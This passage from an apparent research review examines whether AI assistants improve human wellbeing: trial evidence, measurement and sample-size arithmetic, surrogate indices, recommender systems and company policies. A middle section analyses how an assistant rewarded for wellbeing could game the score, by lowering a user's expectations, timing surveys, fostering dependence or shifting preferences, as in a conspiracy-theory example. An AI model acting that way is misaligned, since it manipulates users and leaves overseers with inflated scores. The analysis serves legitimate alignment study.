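| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | Colder versions of the model | 4 weeks | Llama-3.1-70B | More attachment, no clear health benefit |
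| Cachia and colleagues | 486 American students | Waiting list | 6 weeks | Flourish, in late 2024 | More pleasant feelings, no change in unpleasant ones |
| Gong and colleagues | 5,686 adults with symptoms | Mixed | 1–16 weeks | Therapy chatbots, mostly scripted | Less depression, with a smaller effect later |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults | Questionnaires only | 3 weeks | Therapy app or GPT-4o | Less depression on one of two measures |
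| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Other ways of using ChatGPT | 4 weeks | GPT-4o | Small differences in loneliness |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | One day without AI | 2 weeks without AI | Assistants available in mid-2026 | Less loneliness without AI, no clear change in mood |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 Character.AI users | No random comparison | About 12 months | Character.AI | Slightly lower wellbeing with sustained use |

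The positive results mostly come from trials in people who had symptoms to reduce, or from comparisons with people who received no intervention. Trials in the general public that compared one conversation with another mostly found little or no difference in wellbeing. Both findings could be right, because talking to an AI might help a little whatever the topic, and a comparison between two topics would miss that benefit.

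The models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, also date from 2024, and much better ones have since replaced them. A newer model might give wiser advice or notice more about a user's life. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for five days. Participants felt closer to the AI each day, whether or not it had information about them, but the researchers were studying attitudes to AI and its advice rather than wellbeing. Zhao and colleagues' trial did cover the AI assistants of 2026, but only by taking away people's access to them. As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have given people a 2026 model for several months and compared their wellbeing with that of people who went without one.

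### Adaptation, or too little treatment?

Only a few of these results are evidence of adaptation, in which a change continues but its effect shrinks. The clearest evidence is from the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people kept talking to the warm model but enjoyed it less and got a smaller lift in mood from each conversation. However, the trial found no clear gain in general wellbeing from the model's warmth, so it is evidence of adaptation only to the pleasure of the conversations.

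Participants in the advice trial had a single 20-minute conversation, so it is unsurprising that their mood had returned to normal two weeks later, and this is poor evidence of adaptation. The fading effects of therapy chatbots are also poor evidence, because the treatment had ended before researchers measured the effects again. The Flourish trial provides slight evidence against adaptation, since the gain in pleasant feelings was larger after six weeks than after four, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Nobody knows what happened to the gain after six weeks.

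Most of the trials also involved very little treatment. Participants used Flourish for at most two hours over six weeks, and Kirk and colleagues' model for about two and a half hours over four weeks. More hours of the same conversation might not help, because people were already enjoying it less. Lottery prizes, cash and better neighbourhoods produced lasting gains by changing people's circumstances. An AI could help someone find a better job or get treatment for depression, but a follow-up after three weeks would probably be too early for them to have found the job.

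Testing this would require a trial of at least a year that tracked people's work, health and relationships as well as their ratings. It would also need a comparison group without AI, but Zhao and colleagues point out that people who don't already use it are becoming harder to find. Researchers may have to pay regular users to give it up, and few are likely to accept that for a year.

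## Could long-run wellbeing be measured well enough to train an AI on it?

Companies train AI assistants largely on which replies people prefer at the time. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. People judge an assistant's replies, and developers use those judgements to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which replies people will like. The assistant then writes many more replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If one reply scores a point higher than another, the standard formula implies that people prefer it about 73% of the time, or 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹).

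Rating replies one at a time works well for a question about a spreadsheet, because the person can see at once whether the answer helped. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that it works badly for advice about people's lives. Anderson and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a love interest's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting every time, so it gets high ratings. Over several weeks, such replies can keep the person from facing the truth, but ratings of single replies don't measure that harm. Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing.

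### The long-run target

Training for lasting wellbeing would need a different score, such as

value of a system = Σ (wellbeing in year t with the system − wellbeing in year t without it),

where the sum runs over all users and all later years, and the result is in wellbeing-years. Suppose a woman would rate her life 6.0 in each of the next three years without the system, and 6.4, 6.2 and 6.1 with it. Her gain is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 wellbeing-years.

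Nobody can calculate this score for one person, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system. Researchers can only estimate an average, by giving the system to a random half of a large group. They also have to decide what "without" means, for example no AI or last year's model. That choice doesn't affect a comparison between two versions of the system, because the "without" term is the same for both and cancels out. But the better version may still leave people worse off than no AI would.

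### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error is about √(2/n), as in the trials of wellbeing exercises, and solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives

n ≈ 16 ÷ d² people per group.

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people.

A trial needs fewer people if researchers also measure wellbeing at the start, because they can adjust for differences that already existed. If starting and final scores have a correlation of r, the trial needs only 1 − r² times as many people, or 64% as many when r = 0.6. But if 20% of people drop out before the last survey, researchers have to recruit 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many.

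| True effect (d) | Points on a 0 to 10 scale | People per group | With a baseline measurement (r = 0.6) | With a baseline and 20% drop-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 400 | 256 | 320 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 6,400 | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 40,000 | 25,600 | 32,000 |

No single user would notice an effect of 0.02, but across 100 million users, 0.04 points for one year comes to 4 million wellbeing-years.

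If half of the participants stop using the system and gain nothing, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations shrinks to 0.025, and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it. Uneven drop-out is worse because it biases the result, and recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias. Suppose an extra 2% of one group leaves, and those people are one standard deviation less happy than average. The average of those who remain rises by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is as large as the smallest effect in the table.

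### The Facebook and Instagram experiment

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues have already run a trial on this scale, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Participants reported before and after how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

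Staying off Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. By the usual conversion, that is about 0.12 and 0.08 points. The Facebook result was very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.016), but not after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested.

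These results fit the formula. About 17,800 people finished the Facebook trial, but its groups were unequal, so it was about as informative as a trial with two equal groups of 7,000. Groups of that size can reliably detect an effect of about 0.05, even without a baseline measurement. The smallest effect the Instagram trial could reliably detect was about 0.055, slightly larger than the effect it found.

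Seven earlier trials of giving up social media for at least a week were much smaller, the largest with 1,955 people. Their margins of error were on average 4.6 times as wide as the one for Facebook, and their combined estimate was 0.11, nearly twice the Facebook estimate. Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effects without random assignment, by comparing heavier users with lighter ones and by following the same people over time. These estimates were wrong in unpredictable ways and sometimes had the wrong sign. An AI company that analysed its users' records instead of running a trial could make the same mistakes.

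The experiment has limits as a model for AI trials. Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, and the researchers estimated the effect of five extra weeks away from the platform, not of a year. Only 10% of Facebook participants and 13% of Instagram participants dropped out, but more would probably do so in a longer trial. People who stayed off a platform were also about two percentage points more likely to answer the last survey, although correcting for this hardly changed the results.

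Comparing two versions of an AI assistant would be easier in some ways. Nobody would have to give anything up, and participants wouldn't need to know which version they had, so their expectations couldn't favour one. However, the difference in effect between two versions is probably smaller than the difference between having an assistant and having none.

### Which reply made the difference?

A trial can show that one version of an assistant is better for people than another, but training an assistant also requires knowing which replies to encourage. Suppose an assistant raises its users' wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations over a year in which each user receives 1,000 replies. The average reply then contributes 0.00005 standard deviations. A trial would need 16 ÷ 0.00005² = 6.4 billion people per group to detect an effect that small, or 12.8 billion across both groups, which is more than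 the world's population.

This is the credit-assignment problem. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, adds that a user's life changes for many reasons unrelated to AI, and that diaries and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale. It also says that evidence on long-term effects usually arrives too late to influence how developers train a model.

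Training doesn't need a precise estimate for every reply. A developer could give all 1,000 replies the same score, based on how the user was doing at the end of the year, and hope that the errors average out over many users. The learning signal would be correct on average but extremely noisy, because a good reply would get a low score if the user's mother then died, and a useless reply would get a high one if the user fell in love.

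Researchers have found ways to divide credit for an outcome among earlier decisions when the delay is short. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) deals with a coaching program that makes 12 decisions a week but has only one weekly outcome to learn from. Its method divides the weekly reward among the decisions using measurements taken after each one. Reward shaping instead uses predictions of the final outcome. Suppose a user's predicted wellbeing starts at 6.0, moves to 6.1 after one conversation and 5.9 after a second, and the measured result after a third is 6.3. The conversations receive rewards of +0.1, −0.2 and +0.4, which add up to +0.3 whatever the predictions in between were. Bad predictions slow down learning but don't change which behaviour gets the most total reward. Shaping only helps to divide the credit, as Anderson and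 colleagues point out, so someone still has to choose the right outcome and measure it.

A third approach replaces the person with a simulation. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) scores each reply by how much a simulated user's state has improved several turns later. Looking one turn ahead misses delayed effects, while looking far ahead mixes in the effects of later replies, so the researchers choose a horizon in between. The great advantage of a simulation is that researchers can return to the same moment and try a different reply. But this method measures change over a few turns of conversation rather than a year of someone's life, and its scores are only as accurate as the simulated user.

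### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Waiting a year for every result would make training very slow. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to estimate long-term effects sooner. It needs a short trial and a separate set of data that follows other people for longer. Researchers use the long-term data to learn how early measurements, called surrogates, predict the late outcome. They then apply that prediction to everyone in the trial:

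surrogate index = predicted late outcome, given a person's early measurements and background

estimated long-term effect = average index in the treated group − average index in the comparison group.

Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, whose participants researchers had followed for nine years. Over the whole period, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The average gain in the first year and a half was 11.7 points, so assuming it would last would have given nearly twice the true figure. The index combined Riverside data from only that first year and a half with long-term records from three other places in California, and estimated the nine-year gain at 6.1 points.

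The method still worked when the early gain faded, because early advantages in employment had faded similarly in the other places. So fading alone doesn't break the method, which relies on two stronger assumptions. First, the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements, so two people with the same early measurements and background have the same prospects whether or not they were treated. Second, early measurements predict late outcomes equally well in the trial and in the long-term data. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. People who click on an informative advert often buy the product, but clickbait gets clicks without making anyone want the product. A company that learned from informative adverts would badly overestimate the sales from clickbait.

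Early mood could mislead an AI developer in the same way. Suppose that, in ordinary survey data, people whose mood is 1 point higher in January are 0.6 points more satisfied with their lives the following January. Much of that link exists because cheerful people tend to have lasting advantages, such as good health, secure jobs and close friends. Now suppose a developer tests two assistants. One is entertaining and raises mood by 0.3 points after a month, but this effect halves every three months. The other keeps urging people to call old friends and apply for better jobs. This barely changes their mood in the first month but improves their lives within a year.

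| | Entertaining assistant | Nagging assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on mood after one month | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Predicted effect on life satisfaction a year later (0.6 × mood effect) | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Actual effect a year later | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The index overestimates the entertaining assistant's effect about ninefold, which leads the developer to choose the wrong assistant. The error arises because the index scores a temporary lift in mood as if it were the kind of lasting difference that usually separates cheerful people from gloomy ones. Recruiting more people would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

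Better surrogates would help. The developer could measure mood several times, since an effect that is already shrinking by the third month probably won't last the year. The appeal of companion-like AI, for example, shrank during the month-long British trial. The developer could also track sleep, savings, work and time with friends, some of which improved along with life satisfaction in the German cash trial. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates at once and building a library of those that have correctly predicted long-term effects in past trials. For AI and wellbeing, that library would have to start with trials that last a year or more.

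### What recommender systems have tried

Companies that recommend videos and posts have faced a similar problem for years. They used to choose content mainly by clicks and watch time, which are plentiful but don't show whether people are glad they watched.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, now also asks viewers directly, using a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?" (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the viewers who see it respond, so the company gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. Data on clicks and watch time are far more common and could drown out these answers, so the researchers trained a separate part of the model on the answers. In live tests, the new system increased satisfaction and watch time.

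That is a success for survey-based training, but the question concerns a video that the person is still watching. Someone can be satisfied with each of 200 videos and still regret spending the evening on them. Li and colleagues also checked their question by showing that satisfied viewers watched and liked the videos more. This suggests that people answered sensibly, but it can't show that their answers capture anything watch time misses.

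People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. *USM* (2024) describes a system that predicts how likely each viewer is to respond and uses the prediction to correct the results. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) describes the settings people choose for themselves as the best evidence of what they want in the long run, but only a fraction of users change any settings.

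Other companies have tried to look further ahead, but by "long-term" they usually mean that people keep coming back:

- At Google, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, used early signals to predict whether people would revisit a platform, because a single recommendation has too weak a link to later visits.
- At Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked people whether they intended to return for similar content.
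- At Pinterest, the researchers behind *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) linked the posts people saved to their later visits. In an experiment with 24 million users, the new system raised the number of active users by 0.1%.

The Pinterest result shows that a company can detect small effects when it records the outcome automatically for everyone. Wellbeing isn't recorded this way, and return visits are a poor substitute. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people in the comparison group spent a week off Facebook or Instagram and then went back to using it on about 90% of days. A company judging by return visits would count them as satisfied users, but people who stayed off for longer felt slightly better.

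*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found little or no published research on how people's experience of recommender systems changes over time. Denton and colleagues call optimising these systems for long-term wellbeing an open challenge.

### Comparing systems, choosing policies and rewarding replies

Comparing whole systems is feasible now. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations after a year, a company would need about 10,000 volunteers in total, under the assumptions in the table above. If people signed up at the same rate as in the Facebook experiment, where 10.6 million invitations produced 19,857 participants, the company would have to invite about 5.5 million users. Large AI companies have that many users, but only the largest could send the roughly 34 million invitations needed to detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations.

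The main drawback is the delay. Developers replace their models every few months, so both versions would probably be out of date by the end of a one-year trial. The result would still help show whether a product harms its users, but it would come too late to help developers choose between those two models.

Testing policies avoids part of this problem. A policy here is a general rule for how an assistant behaves, such as how warm it is, how readily it disagrees, or whether it encourages people to see their friends. Developers can apply a rule that worked in one model to the next, although they have to assume it will have a similar effect there. Testing ten policies on about 5,000 people each would take 51,200 volunteers. Even if all ten were equally good, chance alone would make the top one look about 0.02 standard deviations better than the average, so developers should test the winner again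 on new people before adopting it. Making a handful of such choices a year would be a very slow form of training, but each choice would be based on measured wellbeing.

Developers cannot feasibly measure the long-run effects of each reply and reward it accordingly. The realistic alternative is to train a model on data from long trials to predict people's later wellbeing from their conversations, and to use its predictions as the reward. Anderson and colleagues suggest this and a cheaper option, which is to reward features of a reply that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging someone to consider another person's point of view. Both options reward a surrogate for wellbeing, and a reply can have the right features, or resemble the replies that happy users received, without doing any good. Training would also push the assistant towards replies whose benefits the predictor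 overestimates, so developers would need to keep checking its predictions against new long-term trials.

Such trials depend on people agreeing to answer personal questions for months. Critics worry that the answers would be too noisy and that collecting them could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and propose short, voluntary follow-ups. Developers would first use these to evaluate models, and only later, if the measures prove valid, to train them. That order makes sense because a flawed survey used as a reward would influence millions of replies before anyone noticed the flaw, whereas using it to compare two finished models may lead to only one bad choice.

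## What would an AI learn to do if it were rewarded for human wellbeing?

A reward based on survey answers goes up whenever the answers go up, whether or not people's lives have improved. If users happened to rate their lives higher after an assistant advised them to expect less, training would make that advice more common, even if the assistant never planned to deceive anyone.

### Five ways to raise the score

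Consider Paul, who dislikes his job and rates his life 6 out of 10. In the closing-gap model of adaptation, his wellbeing depends on how his circumstances compare with his standard. Two more terms cover how he answers a survey:

answer = baseline + (circumstances − standard) + change in scale use + effect of timing.

An assistant could improve Paul's circumstances by helping him find a better job, or lower his standard by persuading him that most jobs are like his. In this model, both make him feel better. The assistant could also encourage him to think of 10 as an ordinary good life instead of a perfect one, and he might then answer 7 without feeling any different.

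The timing of the survey can matter just as much. Suppose Paul's daily answers vary around 6 with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the assistant can tell which of two days is better and sends the survey that day, his average answer rises by about 0.56 points, which is more than people gain from a typical wellbeing exercise. Developers can prevent this by fixing the survey dates in advance.

The fifth way is to make Paul dependent on the assistant. Suppose it does nothing for his wellbeing, but he would drop to 5.5 if he lost it. A trial that paid a random half of users to give up the assistant would measure a benefit of half a point, while one that compared Paul with people who had never used it would find none. People can also become dependent by losing skills. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI at first, then gradually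 lost some of their expertise.

### Lower expectations against a better job

Suppose Paul's assistant has three options. The first is to help him retrain, which lowers his wellbeing by half a point in the first year. From the second year, a new job improves his circumstances by 2 points. A quarter of that gain lasts, and the rest shrinks by 30% a year. The second option is to persuade him to expect less from work. His standard falls by 1 point and then gradually returns to its old level, so this gain also shrinks by 30% a year. The third is to repeat that persuasion every few weeks, which keeps his standard 1 point lower permanently.

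| Years counted | Wellbeing-years from retraining | From one talk | From regular talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.19 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 2.77 | 5.00 |
| 7 | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 8.80 | 3.24 | 10.00 |

An assistant scored over one or two years would leave Paul in his old job and choose the regular talks. Over three to six years, retraining scores higher because its benefits have had time to arrive. Over seven years or more, the talks score higher again, because they are worth 1 point every year, while the gain from the new job eventually falls to half a point.

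A longer horizon therefore corrects the bias against slow help, but it also increases the reward for lasting influence. The assistant could also combine retraining with the talks, and the talks would add to its score over any horizon.

### Rewards that the system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the general problem. They describe a person at time t by a "cognitive state" θₜ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state comes with its own reward function R, a rule for scoring what happens. A system that tries to please people moment by moment then maximises

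total reward = Σ R(what happens at time t, as judged by the person in state θₜ).

The system's actions affect what happens, but they also affect θ, so the system can change the judge.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes this at first and scores it at −100. But the first exposure makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. The total is zero after two rounds and positive from the third round on, so the system gains by converting him.

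Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after switching. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the switch. Paul's case differs slightly because his standard would recover if the talks stopped, but the outcome still depends on the same comparison, here 1 point a year against half a point.

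Shortening the horizon removes the incentive for slow influence and leaves less time for any influence to increase reward, but a system can still gain from quick tricks such as clickbait. Clickbait is rewarded immediately, and only a system with a longer horizon takes account of the later loss of trust. So developers can't remove every incentive for harmful influence by adjusting the horizon.

They could instead choose a different judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for doing so and find a flaw in each.

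| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all their earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Holds them to views they might outgrow |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them improve their values |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves the system with nothing to do |
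| The person at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Permits quick tricks and limits what the system can do |
| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

A system that judges its actions by the person's original preferences can go badly wrong. In another example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he gets. The last rule in the table avoids this by allowing only actions that every possible version of Derek prefers to the system doing nothing. Since the versions disagree about poetry, a system following this rule may not be able to help him at all.

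These are toy examples with numbers the researchers chose. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having settled which version of a friend should judge the help.

### Being content with very little

Philosophers worried about this kind of influence long before language models existed, because poverty and oppression can also teach people to expect less. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences that change in this way adaptive preferences. He distinguished them from the results of deliberate efforts to want less, as when someone trains themselves to be content with a simple life. On this view, it matters whether Paul asked for help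 caring less about work or the assistant changed his mind without his noticing.

The economist Amartya Sen often cited a survey from 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although Sen considered widows an especially deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it as unjust. An AI system trained to maximise satisfaction would have had a reason to cancel that programme, because it led the women to feel angry about their conditions.

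Sen and Nussbaum prefer to judge lives by what people are able to do and be. Nussbaum's list of these capabilities includes bodily health, education and the freedom to form relationships. By this standard, Paul's assistant would be rewarded for giving him better options, but not for making him content without them. But someone has to write the list, and people may disagree about what belongs on it.

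The examples also don't justify ignoring what poor people say about their lives. They are far from fully adapted to poverty, as the gains from cash transfers show.

### Which of these outcomes are failures?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes in their brains. They would believe the experiences were real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to use it, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person and stay in touch with reality. If he was right, people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

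Hedonists can reply that people simply prefer the life they already have. When Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine they were already in such a machine, about half chose to stay. So the thought experiment is weaker evidence against hedonism than it first appears, but it still shows why the main theories of wellbeing imply different judgments of Paul's assistant.

| What the assistant does | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective-list theories |
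|---|---|---|---|
| Helps Paul get a better job | Good if he feels better | Good if he wanted it | Good if it brings things like achievement |
| Lowers his expectations | Good if he feels better | Depends on whether his old or new desires count | No benefit in itself |
| Makes him dependent | Good only if the pleasure outweighs any distress | Depends on what he wants | Bad if he loses friends or skills |
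| Changes how he uses the scale, or when he answers | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

The tricks in the last row don't count as raising wellbeing under any of the three theories, so developers can guard against them without deciding which theory is right. For the other outcomes, developers have to decide what wellbeing is or let users decide.

### An optional mode for long-term wellbeing

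Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that leaves much of this decision to users. They define wellbeing broadly, as how well a person's life goes over time, and suggest outcomes such as less regret, better relationships and progress towards goals. They describe three tensions that developers would have to resolve.

Immediate and long-term benefit can conflict, so the proposed mode would judge whole conversations by what happens afterwards instead of rating single replies. It would also watch for worrying patterns, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing certainty based on weak evidence. Anderson and colleagues describe a reported case in which a speculative late-night chat grew into days of constant use. The user slept and ate less and less, while the assistant kept reinforcing a sense of progress and urgency. In the proposed mode, the assistant would slow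 such a conversation down, point out the pattern and encourage contact with other people.

The user's interests can also conflict with other people's. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister may enjoy hearing that the sister is to blame, but the sister's interests matter too. Anderson and colleagues want limits on harm to other people and checks on whether an assistant flatters some groups and challenges others.

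The last tension is between choice and guidance. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, and users could always overrule it or change its role.

The proposed outcomes are harder to game than a single rating, but an AI could still game them. Paul would feel no regret about a career he no longer wants, and an assistant could improve his progress towards his goals by suggesting easier goals. Anderson and colleagues would also set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. These limits help only if developers can recognise manipulation when the user is happy with the result.

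### Paternalism and profit

Critics of the proposal worry that an assistant trained for people's long-term good would impose its makers' values. Anderson and colleagues compare a good adviser to a parent who doesn't give in to every request for candy, which lends the worry some support because most users are adults. Denton and colleagues point out that standards of wellbeing differ between cultures, so developers have to say whose welfare they are promoting and by which values.

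Anderson and colleagues reply that people would choose the mode, see its reasons and be able to leave. They add that it would not replace the ordinary assistant, which they think works well for tasks like coding. They accept that default settings and labels can still steer people, and want companies to have these audited too.

Letting people choose doesn't settle cases where their choices conflict over time. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Anderson and colleagues' rule would let her overrule the assistant. That protects her freedom but makes the assistant least useful when she is most tempted. As a compromise, she could decide in advance how hard her instruction is to cancel, for example by requiring a day's wait.

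The commercial objection is that companies have little reason to build such a mode. Many charge by usage or aim to keep customers, so they profit from continued conversation even when a user would be better off with less. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems might gradually shift what people want in commercially valuable directions. A company could then claim to be serving wishes that it had shaped itself.

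In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI argues that its interests coincide with its users' because people who get real help will want to keep subscribing. A flat subscription weakens the incentive to drag out conversations. But people also pay for things they are merely attached to, and in the month-long British trial, a warmer AI increased attachment without any clear benefit to wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each mode is trained for and to repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update, so outsiders can check. Disclosure makes it harder to sell an engagement-driven product as a wellbeing product, but it doesn't make products that improve wellbeing more profitable.

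### Less direct approaches

An assistant could also benefit people without aiming at their wellbeing. After a depression in his youth, the philosopher John Stuart Mill concluded that people find happiness only by aiming at something else, such as an art or the good of others. "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so," he wrote. Henry Sidgwick named this the paradox of hedonism, but thought people can sensibly pursue happiness as long as they put it out of their minds to some extent.

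The paradox concerns people who pursue their own happiness, so an assistant that pursues someone else's wouldn't necessarily fail. Parents often make their children happy on purpose. The paradox does count against an assistant that keeps asking users how happy they are. A stronger reason for an indirect approach is that it removes the incentive to game measures of wellbeing. An assistant rewarded for finding Paul suitable vacancies gains nothing by lowering his expectations or asking how he feels on a good day, although it might still interpret "suitable" too loosely.

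Letting users set the goals avoids the need for a theory of wellbeing and respects people who value something above their own happiness. It works less well for people with adaptive preferences. The women Nussbaum describes might not have asked for clean water, and Derek would have asked for help becoming a poet. The approach also works only if the assistant doesn't influence the choice of goals.

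Wellbeing could instead serve as a limit. A developer might train an assistant to be useful and withhold any version that lowers users' wellbeing in a trial. Once a version passes, a higher score brings no further reward, so there is much less pressure to inflate it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies limits to influence itself. It assumes that nobody can observe a person's true wellbeing directly, and restricts what a system may do according to people's preferences about how they are willing to change. Paul could allow his assistant to challenge his career plans but not to reduce his ambitions. He would have to set these limits before the assistant had much influence over him, and he might not foresee every kind of influence he would object to.

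Using wellbeing only as an audit measure weakens the pressure further, because the assistant never trains on the score. Auditors can combine ratings with outcomes that are harder to inflate, such as whether people found work or saw more of their friends. Some pressure remains if a company keeps whichever version scores best, but far less than in training. Combining such audits with goals that users set seems the safest use of current wellbeing measures, though it would probably miss some of the benefits that training directly on better measures might bring.

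### What AI companies say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they care about users' long-term interests. Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to weigh those interests case by case. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values, lists wellbeing among the things Claude should consider when it helps someone, along with the person's immediate request, deeper goals and autonomy. It calls for Claude to give weight to people's "long-term flourishing" without being paternalistic.

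The constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so relying on Claude to write it can be fine, but this changes if they have said they want to improve their skills. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it while showing that it cares about their having other sources. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something of value and not because they feel compelled to. Reflection is a better test than momentary approval, but it has the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe. If the assistant has already changed what a person values, that person may endorse the reliance for the same reason that Bob endorses conspiracy theories.

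OpenAI gives its models less room to decide what is good for people. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in an order of priority the company sets. OpenAI also commits to training for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

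OpenAI has changed ChatGPT with users' wellbeing in mind. In 2025 it withdrew an update that had made the model too agreeable, and it added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. If someone asks whether to leave a boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help them think it through instead of giving an answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes training the model to recognise distress and guide people towards professional care where appropriate. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company also began to treat emotional reliance on AI as a safety risk and to train against exclusive attachment to ChatGPT.

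These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models don't always behave that way. What the companies measure also matters. OpenAI says that it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about clicks or time spent, and that it is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term. But it also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People could return because the advice is good or because they have become dependent, and return rates can't be used to tell which.

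## How much higher could wellbeing realistically go?

Set point theory is partly right, because genes do influence people's usual level of wellbeing, but that influence doesn't put a ceiling on it.

### What twins reveal

Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes. Researchers estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. A rough formula is

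heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

*Genetics, personality and wellbeing* (Røysamb, Nes and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,516 Norwegian twins aged 50 to 65. Life satisfaction correlated at 0.31 between identical twins and 0.15 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 32%, and the study's full model gave 31%. *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components* (Bartels, 2015) pooled the available studies and found a heritability of 32% for life satisfaction and 36% for wellbeing more broadly. Estimates from individual studies ranged from 0 to 64%.

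Genes explain more of the differences between people in long-run wellbeing than in single ratings. Røysamb and colleagues cite estimates that genes account for 70% to 90% of the differences in the stable part of wellbeing. This is compatible with the lower figures for single ratings. If stable differences make up 40% of the variation in a survey, and genes account for 80% of those differences, then genes account for 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the total.

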